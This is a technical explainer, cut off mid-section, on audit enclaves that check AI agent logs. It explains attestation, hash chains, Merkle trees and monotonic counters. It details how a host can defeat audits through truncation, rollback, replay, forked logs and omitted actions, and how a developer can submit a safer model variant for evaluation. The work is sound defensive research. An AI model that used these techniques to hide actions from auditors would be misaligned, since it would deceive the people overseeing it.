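# Rollback, replay and truncation of AI agent logs read by audit enclaves

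## What an attested audit proves, and what the host can still do to its input

An audit enclave is a protected part of a computer in which an auditor's program reads an AI agent's log and releases only the answer to the auditor's question. The agent is software, usually built around a language model, that plans tasks and carries them out with tools, such as sending emails, searching databases and making payments. Its log lists those actions in order. The log often contains customer data and trade secrets that the company running the agent will not want to hand over, while an auditor will not want to rely on the company's own summary. The enclave helps both the company and the auditor because the processor keeps the machine's owner out of the enclave's memory and signs a statement of which program ran inside.

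Attestation covers the program but not the log. The program reads whatever the host machine gives it, and that machine and its disks usually belong to the company under audit. Rollback, replay, truncation, forks and omissions are all ways to give a correctly attested program authentic but misleading records. Researchers on secure processors were already working on this weakness in 2017, mostly with account balances and stored messages in mind.

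### The parties, and one attested query

The *operator* runs the agent and faces the audit. The *recorder* is the component that writes the agent's log entries. The *host* is the physical machine around the enclave, including its operating system, storage and network connection, and is usually under the operator's control. An *enclave* is code and memory that the processor isolates from the host. The term also covers a confidential virtual machine, which isolates a whole guest operating system in the same way. In its security specification for Linux guests on its confidential virtual machines, Intel puts the processor platform, one Intel software module and the guest's software inside the trusted boundary, and treats the host's virtual machine manager as an adversary.

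The host still has considerable power. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), a rollback defence for Intel's SGX enclaves, assumes an attacker who decides when an enclave runs, reboots the machine at will, controls all the ordinary software on it and handles every message in or out.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an agent ever sent money to an account outside an approved list. The query runs as follows, in roughly the sequence that *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes for confidential tests of AI models.

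1. The auditor and the operator agree on the source code of the audit program. The build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets a bit-identical file, so either side can work out in advance what the enclave should contain.
2. The operator starts the program in an enclave. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing control to it. The resulting digests of the initial code and configuration are the *measurement*, M.
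3. The enclave generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in its isolated memory. The public key is PK.
4. The auditor sends a *nonce*, N, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
5. The processor signs a report over all three values, Sign(M ‖ PK ‖ N), where ‖ means that the values stand one after another in a single message. The certificate for the signing key leads back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed report is the *remote attestation*.
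6. The auditor checks the manufacturer's signature, compares N with the number sent and compares M with the expected measurement. If all three checks pass, the auditor opens an encrypted channel to the holder of PK and sends the query.
7. The host passes the log to the enclave. The program checks the log's internal consistency, runs the query and signs the answer with its private key.

The auditor receives two signatures, the processor's on the report and the enclave's on the answer. PK links them because it appears in the report and verifies the enclave's signature on the answer. Neither the auditor's nor the processor's keys are applied to the log in step 7.

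### Right code, recent report, complete log

Three separate facts have to hold before the answer "no such transfer" means what the auditor takes it to mean.

The measurement and the manufacturer's signature establish that the agreed code ran, assuming, as Trask and colleagues set out, that the chip's secret keys have not leaked, the vendor's closed firmware works correctly, and the agreed source code does what its reviewers believe. An operator could start an older, genuine version of the audit program that has a known flaw. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) treats this as a separate attack, software rollback, in which the attacker reinstalls an outdated enclave to reach data that the old version had encrypted. The older program has a different measurement, so an auditor who removes old measurements from the accepted list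 will reject it.

The attestation must be recent, and that is the nonce's job. A report that contains N cannot have existed before the auditor chose N. But the guarantee stops at the moment of signing. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, note that the values in a report may have come into being long before anyone signed them. They write the auditor's test as an inequality:

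time of appraisal − time the nonce went out < threshold

If the auditor sends the nonce at 14:00:00, receives the report at 14:00:04 and allows a minute, the report passes, even if the data behind it is nine days old. To test the age of the data, Birkholz and colleagues add a second term, the interval between the creation of the value and the creation of the report. The verifier must trust the attested machine to state that interval correctly. An audit enclave will have trouble doing so, because in many enclaves today the only clock is on the host, and the log entries were written before the enclave started.

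Last, the data that the code read must be complete and current, meaning that it includes every entry the recorder had written by the time the auditor sent the nonce. A cut-off is necessary because a working agent may add an entry while the query runs. Steps 1 to 7 do not show that the data is complete or current. The measurement covers the program as it was loaded, and the log arrives afterwards as ordinary input. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that data on disk lies outside the enclave's protection, and that two services holding different logs can both pass attestation and integrity checks.

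Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) write in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that "Integrity is not coverage." They grade evidence by the strongest adversary it survives, from 0 for the agent's own narrative to 3 for records produced inside attested execution. Even a grade 3 record can cover just a fragment of the data. In their example, a provider of verification services fetched 3,413 public web addresses a total of 4,734 times and computed digests of the responses. It excluded 82 addresses because the reading might have been partial. For 74 of those, the data stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the instrument's own limit. Each digest was correct for the bytes it covered. This truncation was accidental, but an integrity check would also pass on a record that someone had cut off deliberately.

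Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each record carry a declaration stating whether the observation ran to completion, what population it came from, and what it left out and why. This should work well against accidents, but if the operator has something to hide, somebody still has to establish that the declaration is true.

### What an enclave keeps across a restart

A restarted enclave cannot detect a shortened log by remembering its earlier length, because the enclave loses its memory when it stops. Trask and colleagues explain that the chip creates a new memory-encryption key each time an enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Matetic and colleagues likewise explain that an SGX processor keeps no persistent state between runs of an enclave. The enclave must therefore save anything it needs later to a disk that the host controls, and the host also decides when the enclave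 stops.

*Sealing* deals with part of the problem. The processor derives a key that only this enclave program can obtain, and the program uses it to encrypt and authenticate its data before writing them out. The host can then neither read the file nor alter it unnoticed, but it can keep an old copy and return it in place of the latest one, and the old copy will still decrypt and authenticate. *Chimera* (2026), a recovery design for groups of confidential machines that must agree on a shared state, gives the general rule that sealing protects the integrity of the data the enclave gets back but does not guarantee their freshness.

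Matetic and colleagues give the example of an enclave that holds a bank balance of 300. The user sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, and the balance reaches 0. The attacker then restarts the enclave and supplies the sealed file from when the balance was 300. The enclave accepts it and pays out another 100, for a total of 400 from an account that held 300. *MammothDP* (2026) describes the same attack on an enclave that answers statistical questions about private data and keeps a budget for how much it may reveal in total. Given an earlier sealed file, the enclave uses the same budget twice. An audit enclave that limits the number of questions or stores the length of the log it last saw is vulnerable to the same attack.

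These cases violate *state continuity*, the requirement that an interrupted program resume in the state in which it stopped.

### Hash chains, Merkle trees and monotonic counters

Three constructions recur in nearly every attempt to close the gap.

A *hash chain* links log entries so that each one fixes all those before it. A hash function H turns an input of any length into a short digest, 32 bytes in the common SHA-256, and in practice nobody can find two inputs with the same digest. The recorder computes, for each new entry e_i,

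h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

Take a log with the entries "read invoice", "pay 40 euros" and "send receipt". If someone changes 40 to 400, the second entry's hash, h_2, changes, and so does h_3, which is computed from it. Anyone who kept the old h_3 can detect the change. The hash of the latest entry is the *log head*, a 32-byte value that depends on every entry in the log.

A hash chain has two weaknesses that matter for an audit. First, computing a hash takes no secret, so an operator who can write to the file can alter entry 2 and recompute everything after it. Recorders can make this detectable by signing each new log head with a key the operator cannot use. Second, the operator can delete the latest entries, and signing does not reveal this. If the operator deletes "send receipt", the remaining two-entry chain ends in h_2, every link is correct, and the recorder did sign h_2 when it was the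 latest head. A reader needs h_3 from somewhere else to detect the loss.

A *Merkle tree* does a similar job with a tree of hashes, and allows a short proof that one entry belongs to a large log. The version in general use comes from *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for public logs of website certificates. Each entry d is hashed into a leaf, H(0x00 ‖ d), and each pair of neighbouring nodes into a parent, H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), and so on up to a single root. The different prefixes prevent anyone from presenting an inner node as an entry.

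In an example log with seven entries, d0 to d6, the first four entries hash to the leaves a, b, c and d. Nodes a and b combine into g, c and d into h, and g and h into k. The last three entries combine in the same way into l, and k and l give the root. To prove that d3 is in the log, someone gives the reader d3 and an *inclusion proof*, which is the list of hashes c, g and l. The reader hashes d3 to get d, combines c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l, then checks that the result matches the root.

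The saving grows with the length of the log. For entry 940 of a log with 960 entries, the rule gives a proof of nine hashes. The tree first splits into 512 and 448 entries, the 448 split into 256 and 192, the 192 split into 128 and 64, and the remaining 64 need six more halvings. Nine SHA-256 hashes take up 288 bytes, and the reader never sees the other 959 entries.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but auditors often need to know that something is absent. "There was no prohibited transfer" is a claim about every entry, so a short inclusion proof can't support it. Supporting it requires checking every entry and knowing that none are missing. A root covers only a log of a particular size, so a tree built over just the first 939 entries also has a valid root, and each of those entries has a valid proof under it.

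A *monotonic counter* is a number that can only go up. Suppose it stands at 7. When the enclave saves its state, it raises the counter to 8 and seals the 8 together with the state. At the next save, it raises the counter to 9 and seals the 9 with the new state. After a restart, the host supplies a sealed file, and the enclave continues only if the number in the file equals the counter's current value. If the host supplies the older file, the enclave refuses it because the file contains 8 and the counter reads 9.

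*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes three ways an attacker could try to get around this check. The attacker could replay the old seal, which has a lower counter value; forge a new seal over the old content, which requires the sealing key; or insert stale data under the current root, which requires a hash collision. None of these is feasible if the counter and the cryptography are secure. The design still allows an honest restore from backup, but the restored state receives a new, higher counter value, so it cannot pass for a state that was never restored.

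The counter must be stored where the host cannot reset it, which protocols such as ROTE are designed to ensure. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) points out that hardware counters are tied to one machine, so a system that moves an enclave to another machine without its counter value loses the rollback protection. A counter also does not reveal whether a second copy of the same enclave is running. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 published SGX designs and found roughly 20% vulnerable to attacks that use such copies, including some whose counters did stop rollback.

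A monotonic counter protects only the state of the program that increments it. An audit enclave that reads a log written by another component therefore has no counter value to compare the log with, unless that component incremented a counter for each entry and the enclave can get an authentic reading of it.

### Five manipulations of one log

An agent makes payments for its operator. When the auditor's nonce arrives, the agent's log holds 960 entries, and entry 940 is a prohibited transfer. The recorder chains the entries and signs the log head after each one with a key the operator cannot use. The auditor asks whether the log contains a prohibited transfer. Given all 960 entries, the audit program would return yes and identify entry 940.

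**Truncation** is the removal of the most recent entries so that the rest still verify. In this example, the log has 960 entries and entry 940 records a prohibited transfer. The host supplies only entries 1 to 939 and the signed head h_939. The program recomputes 939 links, finds the recorder's signature valid, searches the entries and reports no prohibited transfer. The attestation is correct and the nonce matches. The operator also had to remove the 20 harmless entries after entry 940, because entry 941 contains the hash of entry 940 and removing entry 940 alone would break the chain. The program could add that it read 939 entries ending in h_939, but this would help only an auditor who had some other reason to expect 960. The time of the last entry is not enough to detect truncation either, since an agent that did nothing all afternoon leaves the same log as one whose afternoon entries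 the operator deleted.

**Rollback** is the presentation of an older, authentic state or log as if it were the latest. Suppose the audit enclave keeps a memory. After an unrelated query about email volume, it sealed the note "log last seen at entry 950", replacing an earlier note that gave entry 900. With the newer note, the enclave could tell that a log of 939 entries had shrunk. So the operator stops the enclave, and the host supplies the 939 entries with the older note. The log appears to have grown from 900 to 939 entries, and the program accepts it. Unlike plain truncation, this attack also replaces the note that would have revealed the missing entries.

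**Replay** means resubmitting an authentic message, log segment or audit result where it does not belong. For example, when the log held 930 entries, another auditor asked the same question and the enclave truthfully signed the answer "none". The host now returns that old answer. If the enclave has been running without interruption, the nonce in the attestation report is not enough to expose the replay, because the old answer carries a valid signature from the same key. The signature on the answer must cover the nonce too. Even then, the host could feed the program an authentic log from a different agent or an earlier session. As one precaution, the record of an audit session in *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) starts its hash chain from a value that includes the session's own ticket, so a segment of one session cannot continue another.

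In a **fork**, or split view, the host keeps two valid histories and shows different ones to different readers. For example, the host copies the recorder's sealed state just after entry 939 and starts two instances of the recorder from it. One records the prohibited transfer as entry 940, the other records a harmless action as entry 940, and both continue to entry 960. The operator's own staff work from one history and the audit enclave reads the other. Both chains verify, both heads bear the recorder's genuine signature, and both logs have 960 entries, so neither reader can detect the fork from its own log alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that certificate logs can also show inconsistent views to different clients, so they tell readers to treat each log as a trusted third party. Shiina and colleagues name two kinds of remedy. Readers or independent witnesses can compare what they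 have seen, or trusted code can keep the latest state of the log out of the log operator's control.

**Omission** means that an action never entered the log. The recorder sits on the agent's payment tool, but the agent makes the prohibited transfer by another route, such as a script that calls the bank directly, so the recorder writes nothing. The log now has 959 entries, and what would have been entry 941 is entry 940. The host supplies all 959 entries with the current head, and nobody has withheld, restored, repeated or duplicated anything. A counter that the recorder raises for every entry correctly reads 959. The only trace of the transfer is in the bank's statement.

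## Audit enclaves that read what the audited party supplies: Agentic Witnessing and Double Blind Evals

Agentic Witnessing and Double Blind Evals both run an audit inside an enclave so that an outsider can get answers about private material without seeing it. In Agentic Witnessing, a language model in the enclave inspects a company's files and answers an outsider's true-or-false questions. In Double Blind Evals, the enclave runs an outsider's secret test questions on a company's secret AI model. In both cases the audited company supplies the files or model, so the value of the answer depends on what ensures that the enclave received the right ones.

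### Agentic Witnessing, step by step

Rowstron designed Agentic Witnessing for questions that call for judgment, such as whether a codebase implements the algorithm that a paper describes. The *verifier* asks the questions and has the same role as the auditor in the payment example. The audited party keeps its files on its own machine and runs three tools that let the language model in the enclave list files, read a file and search the collection. A session runs as follows.

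1. The audited party signs a ticket, T. It contains a random 256-bit number, the time, the audited party's public key and two limits: how many questions the verifier may ask (40 in Rowstron's example) and how many tool calls the enclave may make per question (50).
2. The audited party starts the enclave, which generates a key pair. The processor signs a report over the enclave's measurement and public key, and the audited party checks it. The enclave then receives the ticket and obtains a second report that also covers T.
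3. The audited party hashes every file in its collection, lists the file names with their hashes, and hashes the list. The result is the *corpus hash*, C. The audited party signs C and sends it to the enclave with the list. Both sides then start a hash chain with h_0 = H(C ‖ T).
4. The audited party admits the verifier by signing a token, A, which covers the second report and both parties' public keys. The verifier opens an encrypted channel to the enclave and confirms that the expected program is running.
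5. The verifier sends a signed question, Q, with a running count, n.
6. The model calls the tools. Each call q_i and its result a_i extend the chain: h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ q_i ‖ a_i). Whenever a file arrives, the enclave hashes it and stops the audit if the hash differs from the one on the list.
7. The model settles on a verdict, V, which can only be true, false, unsure or error. The enclave sends V, n and the latest chain value, h_k, to the audited party, which returns the signature S = Sign(h_k ‖ V ‖ A ‖ n). With it, the audited party acknowledges that it showed this evidence and accepts that the enclave reached this verdict.
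8. The enclave signs S together with Q. This is the *public proof*, and the verifier receives one for each question. At the end of the session the enclave also produces a *private proof*, which contains all the questions, the whole transcript and the model's reasons. The enclave encrypts it to the audited party, so the verifier holds a copy but cannot open it without the audited party's help.

The signature in step 7 covers the session token and the question count, so nobody can replay an old answer as a new one. The limit on questions protects the audited party by capping how much the answers can reveal. Forty questions with four possible answers each reveal at most 40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits. But an enclave that keeps its count only in memory would start again from zero after a restart, allowing more questions than the limit.

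Both parties check the enclave before relying on it, but nothing attests the audited party's own machine, which stores the files, writes the list and runs the search.

### What the corpus hash fixes

The audited party commits to its files in step 3, before the verifier asks its first question in step 5, so it cannot swap in clean copies after seeing which files the enclave requests. Rowstron tested this with a model checker, a program that explores every state a protocol can reach. The simulated attacker answered the same request with both a clean and a malicious version of a file, and also replayed old signatures. In every state where the verifier accepted the result, any malicious content the enclave had read was also in the signed chain.

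The audited party learns from the private proof what the verifier asked, so it could remove an unfavorable file between sessions and then offer a second one. The verifier might not notice, because the corpus hash, C, enters the public proof only inside h_k, combined with the rest of the transcript. If the enclave also put C in the public proof in readable form, the verifier could compare the hashes from different sessions.

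The protocol does not show that the list covers the whole collection. Rowstron mentions logs among the material that an audited party may hold, so the payment log can serve as an example. If the operator truncates it to 939 entries before step 3, every hash still matches and the model truthfully reports that it found no prohibited transfer. The enclave guards against files being hidden from the search tool by stopping if it later requests a file that an earlier search should have returned, but this check works only for files on the list.

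Even with a complete list, the model chooses which files to open and can make only a limited number of tool calls, so it may never read the entry that matters. Checking that something is absent from the log requires an ordinary program that reads all of it.

Rowstron relies on deterrence against a dishonest audited party. Malicious instructions hidden in a file might fool the model, but the audited party signs a transcript containing the file's hash, which leaves evidence for a court. Deterrence is weaker against missing entries, because a deleted transfer leaves no trace in the transcript and someone would have to find it in another record first. The signed transcript would then prove that the operator had shown a shortened log, if someone could compel the operator to open it.

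Because of the order of steps 7 and 8, the audited party learns the verdict before it signs, and the enclave needs that signature to issue the public proof. A company that dislikes a verdict can also block the proof by refusing to sign. The verifier will see that an answer is missing, but a third party who sees only the public proofs may not.

### The tests of Agentic Witnessing

Rowstron ran the system on an AMD desktop processor without the necessary enclave hardware, and emulated the enclave and its attestation. The evaluation therefore tests how well a language model can audit files, but not the hardware protection. The model was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which the enclave program reached over the internet with an access key that the audited party supplies. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise. The attestation would not cover the remote model, and the model's provider would see whatever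 files the program sent. A second mode runs a smaller model inside the enclave, but Rowstron did not evaluate it.

The main test used 21 published computer systems papers with public code. For each, the verifier received the paper and the enclave received the code. The verifier worked through five broad questions by asking the enclave between 23 and 54 narrower ones. An audit took about 20 to 85 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the model. For 18 of the 21 papers, the verdict was that the code implemented the paper, and for 19 it was that there was good evidence that the paper's results came from the code.

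Rowstron then gave the verifier a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase. All 42 answers to those two questions correctly became "no". The other three questions concerned only the code (whether it was complete and tested, its quality, and whether its cryptography was correct), so the wrong paper should have made no difference. Yet 18 of those 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron puts the share at under 20%, which would fit a count of all 105 answers. A single verdict on a question of judgment is thus fairly unstable, even when the code is the same.

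As a further check, a coding tool with full access to the code agreed with the earlier verdicts on both paper-related questions for every project and disagreed on 11 of the remaining 63 answers. The tool used the same underlying model and could see the earlier verdicts, so its agreement is weak evidence.

None of these tests included an owner who withheld files on purpose, but missing files affected one result. The verdict on Sarathi-Serve, a system for running language models, was that the code did not support its paper's results, because the experiment scripts and data were absent. The paper directs readers to a separate branch of the repository to reproduce those results, so the verdict was reasonable for the files the enclave received but may be wrong about the project. The missing files counted against the owner, who would have good reason to supply them next time, whereas missing log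 entries help the owner when the question is whether the log contains a prohibited transfer.

### Double Blind Evals: secret questions, secret model

Double Blind Evals addresses a dispute over confidentiality. An evaluator who sends test questions to a company's model reveals them to the company, and they may end up in later training data. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a test contaminated this way to an exam whose questions the student has already seen. The company, in turn, risks losing its most valuable asset if it hands over its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

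In the design by Trask and colleagues, one party rents a machine with enclave support and starts the agreed software on it. Each party checks the attestation, then uploads its private material and its code. The enclave runs code only after both parties have approved it. Either party may black out sections of its code. A checking program then confirms that the hidden sections call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The parties agree beforehand who receives the result.

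The stated adversary is the computer's provider, which might read the data or run a different program from the one it claims to run. The protection holds unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude.

The pilot departed from this model, as Trask and colleagues disclose. The evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a Google Cloud machine with an NVIDIA H100 processor. Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report through its own services. The evaluators could not inspect all the code, because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering work. Outsiders could not reproduce individual builds of the guest operating system, because the builds take private signing keys as an input. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which ran one of the two evaluations,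 knew that not all the code could be inspected and accepted the arrangement.

AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before, from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own prompts on harmful content in the Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the pilot's software, ran an earlier trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That trial used only the old, public GPT-2 model and, according to Trask and colleagues, five rows of a public biology dataset.

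The 2026 pilot shows that organisations will entrust real secrets to such a system. However, Trask and colleagues report no scores, number of prompts or running times, and their figure of less than 5% computing overhead comes from NVIDIA.

The evaluator wrote or selected the prompts and knows whether the set is complete. The weights come from the company under test, which streams them into the enclave after launch, so the measurement does not cover them. The protocol does not have the evaluator compare a hash of the weights with a hash of the model that the public uses. If the company loaded a more cautious variant, the prompts would stay secret, but the score would describe that variant, not the public model. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one.

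### When a hash in the report is enough

For an object that stops changing, there is a good remedy. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes an enclave that runs automated checks on secret source code or model weights and puts a hash of the object into the attestation report with the result. The report covers the hash of

d = (H(S), H(B), H(X), configuration, verdict)

where S is the audited object, B the settings for building it into a program, and X any private supporting material, such as a mathematical proof. The configuration is public, so a reader knows which checks ran.

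The hash lets someone who reads the audit result check whether a model they later use is the one that was tested. Imamura gives the example of a company that offers a secret model through open-source server software. At audit time, the enclave tests the weights and records their hash with the score. When a customer later connects, the server, also in an enclave, computes the hash of the weights it has loaded and includes it in its own attestation. The two hashes match only if the customer is using the tested model, so the comparison would fail if the company had submitted a safer variant for the audit.

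Such designs can reasonably leave out logs and counters, because the same code or weights will still have the same hash next month. Imamura's certificates therefore need no nonce, and many customers can reuse the same certificate while the hardware version behind it remains trusted. The same applies to a test set if the evaluator keeps its hash and asks for that hash in the report.

Imamura warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the customer should prescribe which checks it requires. Imamura also warns that a program may load a library from the machine it runs on, and that this library can change without altering the program's own hash. The prototype ran a security scanner on a Python script inside an Intel enclave and produced a valid report with the hash and the result. It did not cover the later comparison by a customer.

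*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the same principle to a document that someone else wrote. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals and wants to keep the scoring rules secret. One threat is "input silencing", in which the model receives a filtered or altered version of the proposal.

When a file arrives, the agency's software hashes the original as H_orig. It then removes hidden text and metadata that might carry instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned version as H_can. The enclave checks that its input matches H_can, scores it, and signs a bundle containing both hashes, the measurement, the output and a timestamp from a trusted authority. In an appeal, an auditor compares H_orig with the hash of the original in the agency's submission system. A match shows that the evaluation started from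 the submitted file. The auditor also checks whether the cleaning followed the published policy.

The cleaning happens outside the enclave, and Bicakci accepts that a compromise of the logging there would defeat the check. Applicants normally keep their own proposals, so an applicant could hash the file and compare it with H_orig directly. If the agency held the only copy of the original, that would be a weakness. Bicakci describes an architecture but reports no measurements of it.

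### Why the same check fails on a growing log

A submitted proposal's correct hash never changes, but a log has a new correct hash after every entry, so h_939, the head of the truncated payment log, is as genuine as h_960. If the auditor asks for the operator's own copy, the operator can hand over the same 939 entries, and the hashes will match. A head the auditor kept from the previous week, say h_700, would not reveal the truncation either, because the 939 entries correctly extend the 700 it covers.

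The grant agency avoids this problem because an applicant hands over a finished file and can recognise it afterwards. An agent's log is written on the operator's side and keeps growing, and no outsider starts with a copy. An operator could close the log every evening and give the last head to an outsider, which would fix that day's entries, but later entries could still be altered or removed. If the operator hands over a head only when the audit begins, it fixes whatever the operator has left in the log by then, as the corpus hash does in Agentic Witnessing.

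An audit result can at least avoid overstating what was checked. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) requires every log export to state what window it covers and whether that window is complete. If the exporting software cannot tell whether it is complete, the completeness field must be false. Under that rule, the enclave's answer would be "no prohibited transfer in entries 1 to 939, completeness unknown".

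### How far an input can be trusted

Hashes also cannot show that an entry was true when it entered the log. Condrey (2026), in *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification*, addresses this problem in a system that gathers evidence that a person typed a document. An enclave on the writer's computer receives the keystrokes and signs a checkpoint every 30 seconds. The writer may want to pass off machine-written text as their own, and controls everything on the computer outside the enclave. That includes the writing application that passes keystrokes to the enclave, a channel Condrey calls "the weakest link". Condrey defines three tiers of input protection.

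| Tier | How input reaches the enclave | What a cheat must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Through shared memory, with an authentication code on each message | Feed invented keystrokes to the application |
| 2 | Through hooks in the operating system's kernel | Compromise the kernel |
| 3 | Through a hardware path that verifies the physical device | Defeat the hardware path |

At Tier 1 nobody can alter a keystroke on its way to the enclave, but the enclave cannot distinguish real keystrokes from invented ones. Tier 2 makes inventing them harder for ordinary users. It protects much less against the adversary Condrey assumes, who controls the operating system, and an AI company under audit usually controls its servers' kernel too. Tier 3 is the strongest, but Condrey's example of it uses Arm's TrustZone, and he measured only an Intel version of the system.

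Most agent logs would be at Tier 1 on this scale. The operator's software sends the recorder a statement that the agent paid 40 euros, and the recorder signs it as received. An agent has no keyboard, so the nearest equivalent to Tier 3 would be an input signed by the bank. The tiers measure only how hard it is to invent an event, such as keystrokes that a cheating writer never typed. An operator with something to hide is more likely to omit a real payment, and no tier addresses omission.

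Condrey's system does handle one kind of gap in a growing record, the kind left by an enclave crash. The enclave reloads its last sealed checkpoint, continues the chain from there and adds a marker recording how long the interruption lasted. The longer the gap, the less weight the verifier gives the evidence. Recovery took 148 milliseconds on average in 100 trials on an Intel server. An agent's recorder could mark its own interruptions in the same way, but the marker alone does not prevent rollback. Condrey relies on a monotonic counter on Intel's enclaves for that.

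## Monotonic counters and ROTE: keeping a counter on one machine or on several

The truncated payment log passed every check because the audit enclave had no separate entry count to compare its length with. A monotonic counter supplies that count if the recorder raises it once per entry and the operator cannot turn it back. Most of the research has been on handling crashes, making counters fast enough, and stopping the host from running two recorders at once.

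### Raising the counter for each entry

Suppose the recorder in the payment example runs in its own enclave, and the counter is at 939 when the agent requests the prohibited transfer. The recorder takes four steps.

1. It hashes the new entry together with h_939 to get the new log head, h_940.
2. It raises the counter to 940.
3. It seals the pair (940, h_940), and the host writes the sealed file to disk.
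4. It lets the payment go out.

If the host supplies the older file, (939, h_939), after a restart, the recorder refuses to continue, because the counter reads 940.

An audit enclave can use the same counter. By the time of the audit, the log has 960 entries. The audit enclave sends the recorder a nonce, N, and the recorder reads the counter and signs (960, h_960, N). If the host then supplies only 939 entries, the audit program reports that 21 are missing. The recorder must read the counter for each request, because the number in its memory will be out of date if a second copy of the recorder has been running. With these precautions, the audit enclave can detect truncation and rollback, but not omission.

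### A crash that looks like an attack

Steps 2 and 3 change two different pieces of hardware, and the machine can crash between them. The table compares such a crash with a deliberate rollback.

| What happened | File on disk at restart | Counter | Did the payment go out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power failed between steps 2 and 3 | (939, h_939) | 940 | No |
| The recorder finished all four steps, then the operator stopped it and restored the previous file | (939, h_939) | 940 | Yes |

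The restarted recorder has lost its memory, so it can check only the file and the counter, which are identical in the two cases. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* that an enclave in this position may falsely accuse an honest server.

If the recorder accepts a file that is one step behind the counter, it can recover from accidental crashes. But the operator can then repeatedly let the agent make the prohibited transfer, stop the recorder right after step 4 and restore the previous file. If the recorder refuses such files, an ordinary power failure puts it out of service until somebody intervenes.

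For an audit, refusing is the safer choice, but then someone has to decide when the recorder may start again. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes PALÆMON, a service that supplies enclave programs with their keys and keeps the root hash of each program's files. In its strict mode, a program that did not report its final root hash on exit can restart only after a policy change, which a board of several parties must approve. Some board members can hold a veto. If the auditor had one, the operator could not restart a recorder after an unexplained stop without the auditor's approval.

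Reversing steps 2 and 3 seems to remove the ambiguity. If the recorder writes (940, h_940) first and then raises the counter, a crash in between leaves the file one step ahead of the counter. Restoring an old file could never produce that state, so the recorder could accept the file and raise the counter to match.

However, the host can now collect two different files numbered 940. It waits until the recorder has written a harmless entry 940, stops the recorder before it raises the counter, and keeps the file. It then restarts the recorder from (939, h_939), which still matches the counter. This time the prohibited transfer arrives as entry 940, the counter rises to 940 and the payment goes out. After another restart, the host supplies the harmless file, whose number matches the counter. The swap works because the counter records only the number of entries, not their content. A trusted store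 that holds the log head, as Nimble does, prevents it.

Brandenburger and colleagues mention another approach, a form of two-phase commit, in which the enclave repeats an interrupted operation after a crash. This works only if the operation gives the same output every time.

### The speed and lifetime of counter hardware

In 2017 conference slides, Matetic and colleagues reported tests of the counter that Intel supplied with SGX. An increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the processor model. The counter's memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes, which takes three days at one increment every 250 milliseconds or two years at one a minute. By the same arithmetic, an agent that logs 10,000 actions a day would wear it out in 105 days if each action needs an increment.

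Others measured somewhat faster SGX counters. Brandenburger and colleagues found an average of 60 milliseconds per increment on Windows, or about 16 increments per second. *Trust Management as a Service* gives a limit of 20 per second. Even at that rate, a new request waits about 25 milliseconds on average for the current increment to finish and another 50 for its own, and a total of 75 milliseconds allows only about 13 protected updates per second.

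Two common alternatives to the SGX counter are the counters in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that is often a separate chip, and the counter in the replay-protected area of some flash memory. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024), which presents a rollback defence for programs in SGX enclaves, compares both with the SGX counter. The table combines its figures with those above.

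| Counter | Time to increment | Time to read | Writes before it wears out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | 1.05 million | Matetic and colleagues |
| Intel SGX on Windows | 60 ms | not given | not given | Brandenburger and colleagues |
| Intel SGX | at least 50 ms | not given | not given | *Trust Management as a Service* |
| TPM | about 25 ms | about 15 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million | Hartono and colleagues |
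| Replay-protected flash | about 20 ms | 3.8 ms | about 4.3 billion | Hartono and colleagues |

These numbers come from different machines, so small differences between rows mean little. The flash counter's lifetime does stand out, since it would last about 2.7 years even if incremented continuously at 20 milliseconds per increment.

An operator with physical access can also attack the SGX counter directly. Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the mainboard battery deleted all the counters. A recorder that finds its counter missing should stop, because creating a new one would let old files match again.

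### Using fewer increments

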